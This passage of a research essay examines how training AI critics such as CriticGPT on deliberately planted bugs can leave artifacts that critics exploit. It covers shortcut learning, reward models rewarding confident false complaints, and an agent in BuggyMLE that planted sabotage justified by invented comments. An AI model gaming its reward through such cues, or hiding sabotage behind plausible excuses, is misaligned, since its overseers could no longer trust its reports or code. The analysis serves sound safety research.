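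The independence assumption can fail. Clark and colleagues added a number to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis that usually matched the label, and a token at the end that showed whether the number was reliable. The biased model used only the number. When the token marked the number as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the biased model's prediction. On test data with random numbers, it gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%. Letting the main model decide how much weight to give the biased one mostly fixed this, raising the figure to 34.5%.

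In that version, the main model can still learn the cue itself and give the biased model no weight. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, but had to choose its strength using the test data. They report gains of up to 12 points on a visual question-answering test where the usual answers differed from those in the training data.

Their method requires the developer to know what the bias is. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes that requirement by training an ordinary weak model on the same data, so that it learns the biases without being told what they are, and then using a product of experts in the same way.

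A small experiment on SNLI shows how hard the benefit can be to measure. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.1% while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. But the procedure gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, instead of multiplying the two models' predictions as a product of experts does. Clark and colleagues treated reweighting as a separate baseline and found that it works poorly when few examples lack the bias.

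The agreement figures are also hard to interpret because Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. A perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is right. If 45.8% is correct, the training removed all the excess agreement and overshot by 0.8 points. If 57.7% is correct, both models already agreed with the hypothesis-only model less often than a perfect model would.

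In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) penalise a model when it can predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They tested this on a toy dataset in which a premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also had an extra "c" at the end. Without the penalty, a model relied on the "c" and failed when it was removed. With a strong enough penalty, the model learned the actual rule and scored 100%.

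On real data, models trained on SNLI with the new methods did better than an ordinary model on nine of twelve other test sets. But they did worse on SNLI itself, and even on Gururangan and colleagues' hard subset of it, where one method lost 1.8 points and the other 12.4.

Another option is to delete the examples whose labels can be predicted from artifacts. For this, *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, a less compute-intensive form of adversarial filtering. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes one way of running it. The researchers train a simple linear classifier on a random sample of the data, use it to predict the labels of the remaining examples, and repeat this 20 times. They then delete every example that the classifiers got right more than 80% of the time. The classifiers use features from a pretrained language model, so nobody has to specify the artifacts, and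 *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) claims that AFLite can remove previously unknown ones.

Gururangan and colleagues had already given two reasons to be careful about deleting easy examples. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new artifact. Easy examples also teach models real facts about language, such as that a dog is an animal.

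*HypoNLI* shows that deleting examples with artifacts can lower a model's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues deleted every SNLI example containing a phrase that pointed to one label more than half the time, only 4% of the training data remained. InferSent's accuracy gap between easy and hard examples shrank from 38 points to 9 because its accuracy on easy examples fell from 97% to 65%. Its accuracy on hard examples also fell, from 58.9% to 56.0%. A milder threshold of 70% kept 44% of the data and raised accuracy on hard examples to 61.5%, but overall accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.9%.

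Filtering also protects a dataset only against models similar to those used to filter it. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, solved it easily.

### From hypotheses to planted errors

Most parts of NLI have an equivalent in critic training:

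| Natural language inference | Critic training |
|---|---|
| Premise | Task |
| Hypothesis | Answer |
| Worker writes a sentence to fit a given label | Tamperer edits an answer to make it wrong |
| Pairs that people judged but did not write | Natural errors that people found |
| Hypothesis-only classifier | Answer-only classifier |

Planted errors are easier to detect than SNLI labels in one respect. SNLI's workers wrote hypotheses for all three labels, so recognising a worker's style does not in itself reveal the label. Contractors who plant bugs leave their style only in the flawed answers, because the model wrote all the others. A critic that recognised human writing as well as BERT recognised the writers of CommonsenseQA would have a very good cue to which answers are flawed. A tamperer may change only a single line, though, which leaves less text to recognise than a whole hypothesis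 written by a worker.

NLI is a weaker analogy for critics that have to describe the error, as CriticGPT did, because they need more than a cue that an error is present. An NLI model only has to choose one of three labels, so a cue that predicts the label is enough.

Some errors are visible in an answer without the task. A function that calls itself forever is broken whatever the user asked for, and n references to the same list will rarely satisfy a request for n lists. Other errors depend on the task, such as returning the smallest items when the user wanted the largest. An answer-only classifier that beats chance may therefore be detecting artifacts or bugs.

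Poliak and colleagues' network scored 86.6% on an NLI dataset called SPR, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 65.4%. Many of the dataset's hypotheses state that something was "sentient", and the network correctly judged that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues consider such knowledge of the world a different kind of bias from a statistical accident, and not strictly wrong. This is a special case in NLI, but a good critic should find many errors just by reading the answer.

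The remedies therefore need changing before anyone applies them to critics. If the biased model in product-of-experts training reads whole answers, it will learn real signs of bugs along with the traces of tampering, and the main model will have little reason to learn either. Developers could instead give the biased model only features that are unlikely to be evidence of a bug, such as spacing or the style of quotation marks, but that would limit the method to cues they already suspect. The formula also needs a fixed set of labels, so it would suit a critic that only labels answers as flawed or correct. It would not apply directly to CriticGPT, which writes free text and learns from a reward.

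## The cues that tampering leaves behind

Developers can test for a cue, or train around it, only if they have some idea what to look for. The text around an edit can contain cues because it still fits the original answer. The edited passage can contain them too, because it has a different writer and may include an absurd mistake. Tamperers who plant hundreds of errors may fall into habits, and the answers they are given to edit may already differ from the rest. The evidence is good for some of these cues and almost absent for others.

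### Local edit traces

A tamperer often changes one line and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a problem asks how much a bakery earns if it bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls, throws away 6 burnt ones, packs the rest into bags of 5 and sells each bag for £2. A tamperer and a model both introduce the same error in the second step.

| Step | Correct solution | Planted error | Natural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
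| 2 | 96 − 6 = 90 | 96 − 6 = 80 | 96 − 6 = 80 |
| 3 | 90 ÷ 5 = 18 | 90 ÷ 5 = 18 | 80 ÷ 5 = 16 |
| 4 | 18 × 2 = £36 | 18 × 2 = £36 | 16 × 2 = £32 |

In the tampered solution, step 2 ends with 80 and step 3 starts with 90. A critic can notice this without doing any arithmetic, by checking whether each step starts with the number that ended the previous one. The same check misses the natural error, because a model that has written 80 will normally go on to use 80. The tampered solution also ends with the right answer, whereas a natural slip in the middle usually makes the final answer wrong.

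Whether tampering leaves this trace depends on where the error is. If the tamperer had changed the last step to 18 × 2 = £38, no later step would have contradicted it, and the planted error would have looked just like a natural one.

The cues available to a critic also depend on when it has to flag a mistake. The models that Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained had to do so immediately after the wrong step, before any later step could conflict with it, whereas CriticGPT read the whole answer before commenting.

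In code, the leftover text may be a comment, as in the sort-order example, or a name. A tamperer who changes `largest = max(prices)` to `largest = min(prices)` leaves a variable whose name contradicts its value. A model that had misread the request would more likely have written `smallest = min(prices)`.

Some projects effectively require planted errors to leave a contradiction. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors by altering passages in research papers. It uses a checklist to reject any alteration that doesn't contradict evidence elsewhere in the paper, because a claim that nothing contradicts may be unsupported without being provably wrong. One of the researchers audited 40 alterations that had passed and judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous.

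The rule is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs verifiable errors, but it means that nearly every planted error clashes with another passage. Natural errors probably do so less often, because an author who miscalculates a figure is likely to repeat it in the abstract, the text and the conclusion. A reviewer trained on planted errors could learn to look for disagreements between passages and never learn to question a claim that the paper repeats consistently.

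The frequency of these traces in critic training data is unknown. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often their contractors' edits contradicted a comment, a name or a later line.

### Stylistic breaks

An edit can also stand out because someone other than the writer of the surrounding text made it. Suppose a model writes a function that adds up prices using the loop `for price in prices:`, and a contractor replaces that line with `for i in range(0,len(prices)-1):`, adjusting the next line to match. The bug is the `-1`, which makes the loop skip the last price. The counter variable, the unnecessary zero and the missing space after the comma are the contractor's habits. A critic could learn to react to any of them.

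Surprisal puts a number on how much a line stands out. For each token,

surprisal = −ln P(token | all the text before it).

A token that the model gave a 50% chance has a surprisal of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one that it gave a 1% chance has a surprisal of 4.6 nats.

Besides being improbable itself, an edited line can disturb the text after it. Cetoli (*Sleight of Word Benchmark*, 2026) asked 19 open-weight models 100 factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", before the model continued. Over the eight tokens after a swap, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an undisturbed answer to the same question, depending on the model. A rise of 0.54 nats means the model typically gave each of its own tokens about 42% less probability than usual. Part of the rise may have another cause, because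 Cetoli compared these short windows with the average over a whole undisturbed answer, and the two answers diverge after the first swap.

The models' replies seldom reflected this. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, and fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been replaced. The model with the largest rise in surprisal, gpt-oss-20B, commented on the odd word in only 13% of its replies. When models did comment, they often attributed the word to a typo or claimed to have been joking. A critic might similarly react to a break in style without mentioning it, so developers can't rule out the cue just because no critique mentions style.

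Replacing every "the" with "scarf" is much cruder than anything a contractor would do, though. Jhingran (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, compared crude and plausible replacements. A program replaced some of the tokens in passages of web text, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, flagged the tokens with the highest surprisal given only the text before them. GPT-2's recall was 0.90 when the replacements were random tokens from the whole vocabulary and made up 10% of the visible text. It was between 0.003 and 0.076, depending on the settings, when the replacements were plausible in context.

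The low figures are less informative than they look, because the plausible replacements also came from GPT-2. For each one, the program sampled from GPT-2's 50 most likely tokens at that point, excluding the original. The detector was looking for improbable words, but these replacements have low surprisal by construction, as Jhingran acknowledges.

In the main test with plausible replacements, GPT-2 flagged 2.9% of the altered tokens and 4.9% of the untouched ones, so a flag was mild evidence that a token was original. GPT-2 mostly flagged rare words that the human writers had used correctly.

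The experiment also didn't test the kind of errors a critic looks for. Replacing one likely word with another often leaves a sentence true, or at least harmless. Jhingran was mainly interested in a model that fills gaps in a text, and plausible replacements barely affected how well it filled the gaps next to them. Swapped numbers, swapped names and bugs inserted in code matter most in critic training, but Jhingran lists them as cases still to test. Changing 90 to 80 in the bakery problem, for example, makes the solution wrong but looks plausible to a model that doesn't do the subtraction.

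Some plausible edits can be detected despite GPT-2's failure. Jhingran fine-tuned the gap-filling model, which uses the text on both sides of a token, to restore altered tokens. After training on a mixture that included realistic replacements, it flagged 35% of the plausible ones and 1.3% of the untouched tokens. When the same procedure used only random replacements in training, it flagged 15% of the plausible ones. Training on subtle edits evidently helped, and a critic trained on planted errors gets a lot of that training.

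A contractor's edit probably falls between Jhingran's two extremes. It is unlikely to match a model's first choices because a person wrote it, but that person was trying to make it look right. McAleese and colleagues give no surprisal figures for their contractors' edits, so it is unclear which extreme the edits are closer to.

An edit can be easy to detect if the original text has a sufficiently regular style. Developers can create this regularity artificially with a watermark, which steers a model's choice of words into a hidden pattern that a program can check. In *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash planted misinformation in watermarked texts by changing no more than six words in each. The detector recognised the edit in 81.4% of texts with one altered token, 90.9% of those with two and 91.7% of those with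 three to nine. It checked only the pattern and used no knowledge of the subject. Text without a watermark has no such pattern, so its style will be weaker evidence of an edit, but a critic could use it in the same way.

### Implausible mistakes

A tamperer has to be sure that the planted error really is an error, and a gross mistake is the easiest way to be sure. Automated pipelines can add to the pressure to plant gross errors. In *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent plants bugs in working machine learning projects for other models to repair. The pipeline keeps a set of changes only if it makes the program crash or lowers its performance by clearly more than the normal variation between runs. If the damage is too small, the agent gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.

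Claude Opus 5 rated each bug from 1 to 5 for how plausibly a competent engineer could have introduced it by accident. The ratings for the 222 distinct bugs in the three easiest levels of the benchmark were as follows.

| Realism score | What such bugs are like | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overt sabotage, justified by an invented claim about the data or a software library | About 7% |
| 2–3 | A real technique in the wrong place, such as shuffling the inputs without shuffling their labels | Roughly 45% |
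| 4–5 | An honest oversight, such as not switching a network back to training mode after a validation run | Nearly half |

The 222 bugs came from a pool of 364, of which 21 (6%) had scored 1. The researchers had removed nearly all the bugs that did not affect the final test score. This did not reduce the share of sabotage, presumably because sabotage tends to affect the score.

A machine learning practitioner rated 30 of the 222 bugs without seeing the model's scores. The practitioner considered 27 of them plausible and agreed with the model on the realism band for 27. This supports the ratings, but it is one person's view of a small sample, and a sample of this size would include only about two sabotage bugs.

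A case of sabotage might look like this invented line:

`labels = labels - 1  # labels start at 1 in this dataset`

The labels actually start at 0, so the subtraction shifts every one of them. A critic that can look at the data can easily catch this error. But an engineer who made this mistake might well have written no comment, and a critic that can't see the data could still learn that a comment defending an unusual step often accompanies a bug.

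These excuses also appear outside sabotage. In the text-processing tasks, 46.9% of the planted bugs came with a plausible comment justifying the change. This figure covers only planted bugs, so it doesn't show whether such comments are rarer in untouched code. If they are, they could be a stronger cue than the sabotage because there are more of them.

The less realistic bugs also seem to be easier to fix. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs that scored 4 or 5 for realism and 27–28% of the others. The less realistic bugs were easier for all ten models that Wu, Qiang and colleagues examined bug by bug. They measured repairs, and a model may find a bug it can't fix, but a critic would probably detect the less realistic bugs more easily too.

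Sabotage makes up 7% of the data, so it alone would not distort a critic's score much. A critic that caught all of it and 40% of the other bugs would have a recall of 44%. The distortion would be worse with a less capable tamperer, or with one that had no examples of good bugs to follow.

### Tamperer habits

Crowd workers who write examples for language datasets have recognisable habits, and contractors who plant bugs presumably do too. They may prefer certain kinds of bug, put them in certain parts of a function or write replacement code in a certain way. There is almost no measured evidence of this for critic training data. McAleese and colleagues do not break down their contractors' bugs by type, position or author. The closest evidence is that CriticGPT tends to omit errors that were rarer among the inserted bugs. This suggests that the contractors as a group favoured some types, but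 it does not show whether individuals had their own habits.

The way McAleese and colleagues collected the bugs might have encouraged contractors to form habits. They asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A contractor whose bug failed this test had to think of a trickier one, so anyone who found a type of bug that reliably passed had a good reason to reuse it.

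The test was also fairly lenient. If a critic catches a bug with probability p each time, the chance that it misses at least once in three attempts is 1 − p³, so a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time passes 49% of the time. The researchers also did not strictly enforce the rule. The test would have discouraged cues that the existing critic already used heavily, but not cues that a critic would learn only later, from the tampered data. McAleese and colleagues updated the contractors' critic twice during collection and eventually replaced ChatGPT with an early CriticGPT. These changes may have caught some of the later cues too.

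When a program plants the errors, its code determines the types of error and how their positions are chosen. Wu, Kapur and colleagues based their program's error types on mistakes that their models tended to make. They also tried more elaborate ways of choosing the positions, but these made the models no better at correcting errors than random choice did.

Language models might be expected to have strong habits, since they reuse phrases so readily. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, produced a dataset that could help to measure them. They gave GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, programs that people had submitted to programming contests, and asked for exactly one new bug in each. The models could choose from five classes:

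- input and output
- variables and data
- logic and conditions
- loops
- functions

Nobody told the models how many bugs of each class to plant, so the mix in the resulting 8,808 programs reflects their own tendencies. But the dataset has no natural errors by the same models for comparison, because, Granger and colleagues say, collecting them at scale was infeasible. If loop bugs are common, for example, that could be specific to tampering or match the mistakes these models make anyway. The automatic checks also covered only syntax and compilation, so some of the planted "bugs" may be harmless.

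Granger and colleagues also had a model read the code and guess whether its bugs came from a person, a language model or both, which in principle tests whether tamperers leave a signature. It was a small proof of concept with 135 difficult programs, all of which contained bugs, so it can't show whether a signature would help a critic separate flawed programs from correct ones.

Researchers' instructions to model tamperers are indirect evidence of the habits they expect from the models. Granger and colleagues told their models to avoid comments and formatting changes. In the watermark experiment, Gemini was told not to add formatting, emphasis or punctuation. Such rules can prevent one cue and preserve another, because a model that may not touch the comments can't add an excuse for its bug but also can't update a comment that described the original code.

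Quotas can also lead a tamperer to pad its work with pointless edits. The agent in *BuggyMLE* had to change a minimum number of files, separate passages and lines. Of the 364 changes in the original pool, 97 had no material effect on the final test score. The researchers describe most of these as decoys, and removed nearly all of them from the benchmark's first three levels. A critic could learn to treat such edits as a warning that there are real bugs among them.

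### Differences that come from selection

Some cues exist before anyone edits anything, because the answers that receive planted errors are not a random sample. The CriticGPT training data had these lengths, in tokens:

| | Untouched | Tampered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean question | 92 | 110 | +19% |
| Mean answer | 313 | 396 | +26% |
| 95th percentile, question | 334 | 405 | +21% |
| 95th percentile, answer | 547 | 660 | +21% |

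The choice of tasks explains the longer questions. If answers grow in proportion to questions, the choice of tasks also explains about 58 of the 82 extra tokens in the average tampered answer, leaving 24 for the bugs. The estimate is rough because a long question can have a short answer. But the bugs alone probably don't explain all 82 tokens, since that would be several lines of Python, a lot for a subtle bug, and some bugs, such as the repeated list, make the code shorter.

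McAleese and colleagues don't explain why the groups differ. Contractors may have found it hard to hide a bug in a very short function. The researchers also merged data collected over several months, while the models were changing, so tampered and untouched answers could come from different periods. If the assistant's style changed between those periods, a critic could also use that change to tell the answers apart, even though the tampering didn't cause it.

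*Tricky²* has a clearer example of selection. Its programs with only a model's bug started as corrected programs, which were available for 224 tasks. Its programs with both a human's and a model's bug started as faulty programs, from 324 tasks. At least 100 tasks therefore appear only in the second group, so a classifier trained to tell the groups apart could get some answers right by recognising the task.

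Filters applied after tampering serve sensible purposes, but they too make the surviving errors more alike than the original set. The research-paper benchmark keeps errors that contradict another passage, *BuggyMLE* keeps bugs that do measurable damage, and CriticGPT's contractors were meant to keep bugs that a critic sometimes missed.

### What a critic could do with each cue

| Cue | Cause | What a critic could do with it |
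|---|---|---|
| A later step, name or comment still fits the original | The tamperer changed one line and left the rest | Compare parts of the answer and report a mismatch, without working out which part is right |
| A line has a different style | Someone other than the original model wrote it | Go straight to that line and look for a fault there |
| The mistake is absurd | The tamperer needed an error that was certain to count, or lacked the skill to write a subtle one | Catch it by judging the content, while learning little about subtler errors |
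| A comment defends an unusual step | A model justified its own edit | Flag the step without checking whether the justification is true |
| The same kinds of bug recur in the same places | One person, prompt or program planted many errors | Check for the favourites and neglect other errors |
| The edit comes with pointless changes | The tamperer had to meet a quota | Treat clutter as a sign of a bug nearby |
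| The question or answer is long, or comes from a particular period | Different tasks went to the tamperers | Become more suspicious of the whole answer, without learning where the error is |

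## Why a critic might learn the cue instead of the error

Many of the cues that tampering leaves behind would let a critic flag a planted error without understanding it. The worry that a critic will do this rests on four premises:

1. Planted errors carry cues that correct outputs rarely have.
2. The cues are easier to learn than error-finding.
3. Training rewards a critic for using the cues.
4. Natural errors lack the cues, so what the critic has learned will not carry over to them.

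Each premise can be partly true. For example, a cue might accompany only some planted errors, and a critic might learn the cue while also learning to find errors.

Planted errors probably carry cues, though nobody has published how common most of these cues are in CriticGPT's training data. The other premises matter only if at least one cue is strong enough to exploit.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same pattern. When the researchers moved the stars and moons elsewhere,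 it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions and not their shapes.

At least three rules fitted the training pictures. The network could have gone by shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The pictures did not show which rule the researchers wanted, and a test set made in the same way could not show which rule the network had learned. Testing a critic on held-out planted errors has the same limitation. For most of the CriticGPT project, the main measure of success was how often a critic caught Human Inserted Bugs, which came from the same tampering process as the training data.

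Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A critic could similarly learn to recognise the kinds of task that tamperers received.

Networks learn shortcuts partly because the standard loss function for classification pushes them only weakly to keep learning once a simple rule works. In the invented training set where odd spacing marks 80% of tampered outputs, a critic that has learned nothing yet gives every output a 50% chance of being flawed, so the push towards the right label is 0.50. Once it has learned the cue, it gives outputs with odd spacing a 94% chance and the rest 17%. The push on a tampered output is then 0.06 if the cue is present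 and 0.83 if it is absent, so only the fifth of planted errors without the cue still push the critic strongly to learn what errors look like.

However, how easy a feature is to learn depends on the model. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used position as a shortcut, because it is designed to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. A critic built from a large language model has already learned a lot about code. When prompted for a critique, ChatGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human contractors did, with no special training. Such a model may need training mainly to bring out an ability it already has, which would make it less likely to learn the cue instead.

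Prior knowledge doesn't rule out shortcuts, though. BERT had extensive pretraining, but on a dataset of arguments it relied on words such as "not", and its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed such cues. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning to use tools learned to choose a tool because of superficial features of the prompt. The paper suggests that agents may become more susceptible to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. The shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation between the cue and the task fell below about 80%, which suggests that a weak or unreliable cue might do little harm. However, the experiments used synthetic datasets, and that threshold may not apply to critics.

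### What the training signal rewards

The simplest training signal for a critic is a label of "flawed" or "correct". The critic can learn to predict this label from a cue alone, as it usually can from odd spacing in the invented training set.

Even when there are no planted errors, a label leaves the critic's reasons unchecked. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to check mathematical proofs that another model had written. Experts had scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The checker wrote an analysis and then gave its own score, and its reward was

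1 − |checker's score − experts' score|,

provided that it followed the required format. The researchers realised that a checker could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its verdict.

The average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores stayed as accurate as before, so measuring score accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement. The second model also supplied the quality ratings, so part of the gain may come from the checker learning to write analyses that this model rates highly. The starting average of 0.85 suggests that most of the analyses were sound even when the reward did not depend on them.

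Scoring a critique against the reference bug is stricter, because the critique has to name the fault. In the repeated-list example, a critic would earn little for remarking that one line looks out of place. It has to explain that every entry refers to the same list. This scoring doesn't require contractors. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a language model to compare the errors a proof checker reports with the ones experts marked, and uses the result as the reward for reinforcement learning.

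A cue can still help a critic that has to name the fault, because it can show the critic where to look. Suppose an invented 60-line program looks for clashes between room bookings. The model that wrote it always puts spaces around comparison signs, but line 37 reads

`if start<=other_end and end>other_start:`

The missing spaces draw attention to this line. A critic that examines it can work out that `<=` should be `<`, because a meeting that starts at ten doesn't clash with one that ends at ten. Without the cue, the critic would have to consider every comparison, index and edge case in the program.

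Suppose the critic can examine only 10 of the 60 lines closely, and finds the bug 90% of the time when it is on one of those lines. If it chooses lines at random, it catches 15% of bugs. If odd spacing marks the faulty line in 80% of tampered programs and the critic always examines marked lines, it catches 75% of planted bugs. It still catches about 15% of natural bugs.

The critic gets credit only for correct explanations of real bugs. It has learned to explain a fault, which is useful, but it hasn't learned where faults are likely to be, and learning this would earn it little reward. If it doubled its chance of picking the right line without the cue, its recall would rise from 15% to 30% on natural bugs but only from 75% to 78% on planted ones.

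Language models benefit from knowing where a mistake is. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor et al., 2023) found that the models of the time generally struggled to find logical mistakes in written reasoning, even clear-cut ones. When told where the mistake was, the models did better on all five reasoning tasks. Current models are much stronger, but knowing the location should still help them with bugs they struggle to find.

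CriticGPT's training signal was less direct, because it came from a reward model that predicted the contractors' rankings. The contractors knew the reference bug, but the reward model presumably received only the question, the code and the critique. If critiques that quoted an oddly formatted line usually ranked high, the reward model could learn to give them higher scores, whether or not the complaint about the line was right. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and markers of confidence among the features that can lead reward models to favour style over quality, and warns that training another model against the reward can amplify the bias. In the worst case, a critic would learn to make confident, false complaints about unusual lines.

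A better reward can prevent this. *Spurious Tool Use* added a reward for using a tool only when the task needed it, which removed the agents' shortcuts without making them worse at the tasks. The equivalent for a critic is to check each complaint. Shao and colleagues did this with their second model, and Bottman and Oblomkov did it by requiring an input that makes the program fail. Such checks discourage false complaints, but they don't stop a critic from using a cue to decide which line to examine, because the resulting complaint is true.

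### Do the skills carry over?

Natural errors have no tampering artifacts by definition, but a critic trained on planted errors may have learned other things that help it find natural ones. How much they help has to be tested.

The drop can be severe for small, specialised models. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022, *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*) trained CuBERT, a BERT model for source code, to detect places where a program uses the wrong variable. Half the training programs were correct, and half contained randomly inserted bugs. The detector was almost perfect on new programs made in the same way. When the researchers replaced the inserted bugs with real ones of the same type from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. After they added enough correct programs to make the mixture realistic, only 3% of the bugs it reported were real.

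He et al. attribute this to a mismatch between inserted and real bugs, and to the rarity of bugs in real code. Few of the cues that contractors might leave could have contributed, because a program inserted the bugs by replacing one variable name with another. A randomly chosen variable is probably a more obvious mistake than one a programmer typed and overlooked.

The inserted bugs were still useful. The researchers got their best detectors by training first on inserted bugs and then on a set that included a few hundred real ones. Leaving out either stage gave worse results, so the first stage must have taught the detectors something that applied to real bugs.

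### CriticGPT on natural bugs

The strongest reply to this worry is that CriticGPT improved on natural bugs as well as planted ones. The production version of ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so for a fairer comparison McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, for about as long as they had trained CriticGPT. Even without its search step, CriticGPT had higher recall and precision than this model on Human Detected Bugs.

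The critic also found faults in answers that nobody had edited. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some critiques may have persuaded contractors to be too harsh, but traces of editing can't explain the result. *HalluPeer* (2026) similarly inspected what a detector flagged in real peer reviews.

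Critics trained without tampered data were worse at finding natural bugs, which also suggests that the tampered answers taught CriticGPT more than cues.

That comparison relies on GPT-4 as the judge, and it has other weaknesses. The critics trained without tampered answers may have had less data, since simply dropping those answers would probably have left less than half of the total. And if noisier rankings caused the result, as the team suspects, planted bugs could produce a better critic by improving the rankings, while also teaching it cues.

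These results make it hard to believe that CriticGPT learned only cues, but it could have learned some cues along with real skill. Suppose training raises a critic's skill from 30% to 40% and also teaches it the spacing cue. By the formula from the worked example, its recall would rise from 30% to 43% on natural errors and to 88% on planted ones. The critic has improved, but its recall on planted errors greatly exaggerates the improvement. McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching CriticGPT's performance without the critique training would take about 30 times as much pretraining compute. That estimate covers only inserted bugs, so any help from cues would inflate it.

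However, CriticGPT without its search step did relatively better on inserted bugs and left out error types that were rare among them, which suggests that some of its gains were specific to inserted bugs. On detected bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of the production ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to CriticGPT's fewer, more precise claims and its smaller training budget.

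A critic that relied on style would have no particular reason to ignore certain types of bug, so unrepresentative bugs probably explain the omissions better than cues do. The comparison between inserted and detected bugs is also loose, because the researchers used different measures. For inserted bugs, they counted how often a critique included the reference bug, and for detected bugs, how often it was comprehensive.

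Two other projects suggest that natural errors are better training material, though by modest margins. *SAFE* (2026) trains a verifier to check the steps of a model's reasoning as it answers questions. Performance improved by 2.9 percentage points on average when the training set of injected errors also included hard cases chosen to reflect failures in actual use. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that coding agents planted on purpose with bugs they introduced by accident while adding features. Models trained on the accidental bugs did 2% better with half as many training examples. These models learned to fix bugs rather than find them, and neither project tested for cues.

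### Small models trained on planted errors

Wu and colleagues found the worst failure to carry over from planted to natural errors. They used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3.2 families. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku, where each move had to fill a cell with only one possible number left.

In 80% of the training solutions, every step was correct. The other 20% had one to four wrong steps in random places, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. Training did not reward the models for producing the wrong steps. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on correct solutions only.

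The planted errors improved accuracy only a little. On multiplication, the gains were under 5%. On Sudoku, the Qwen and Llama models gained about 10%, and the gemma model did not improve.

To find out why, the researchers took solutions written by the comparison models, cut them off just after the first mistake, and had the models that were trained on planted errors continue them. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of these natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised most of the natural errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake.

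Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop. The first was that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, so the models had no advantage as checkers. They therefore added Sudoku, where it is easy to check whether a move breaks the rules, and the drop occurred there too. They favour the second explanation, distribution shift, meaning that the training examples differ systematically from the cases the model is later given.

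For multiplication, the planted errors closely resembled the natural ones overall. The error-planting program had a better than 15% chance of producing the same error in one attempt for 70% of the Qwen model's faulty solutions and 30% of the gemma model's. The gemma model also had the larger drop in recognition, which fits the researchers' explanation, although two models are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers did not measure the match for Sudoku, where the Qwen model's drop was largest, so the planted errors there may have been unrepresentative in simpler ways.

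The experiments don't separate the effects of cues from those of unrepresentative errors, because Wu and colleagues never varied a cue while keeping the error the same. They did exclude many cues that a human tamperer might leave. Their program changed numbers and moves without changing the style, and no later step could reveal the error.

One possible remaining cue is that a planted answer often differs from the one the model expected, because the program chose steps at random and so often spoiled steps the model would have got right. A model could learn to report a mistake whenever it sees an answer it wouldn't have written. This works for most planted errors but fails for natural errors, which a similar model wrote. It would also explain why the Qwen model sometimes repeated an error after recognising it.

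It is hard to tell whether a critic that flags steps differing from its own answer is finding errors or using a cue. Comparing a step with one's own answer is a sensible way to check it, so the planted errors could be too easy. But a step that differs from the critic's answer also has high surprisal, which is much more common in planted errors than in natural ones because of how the program chose the steps.

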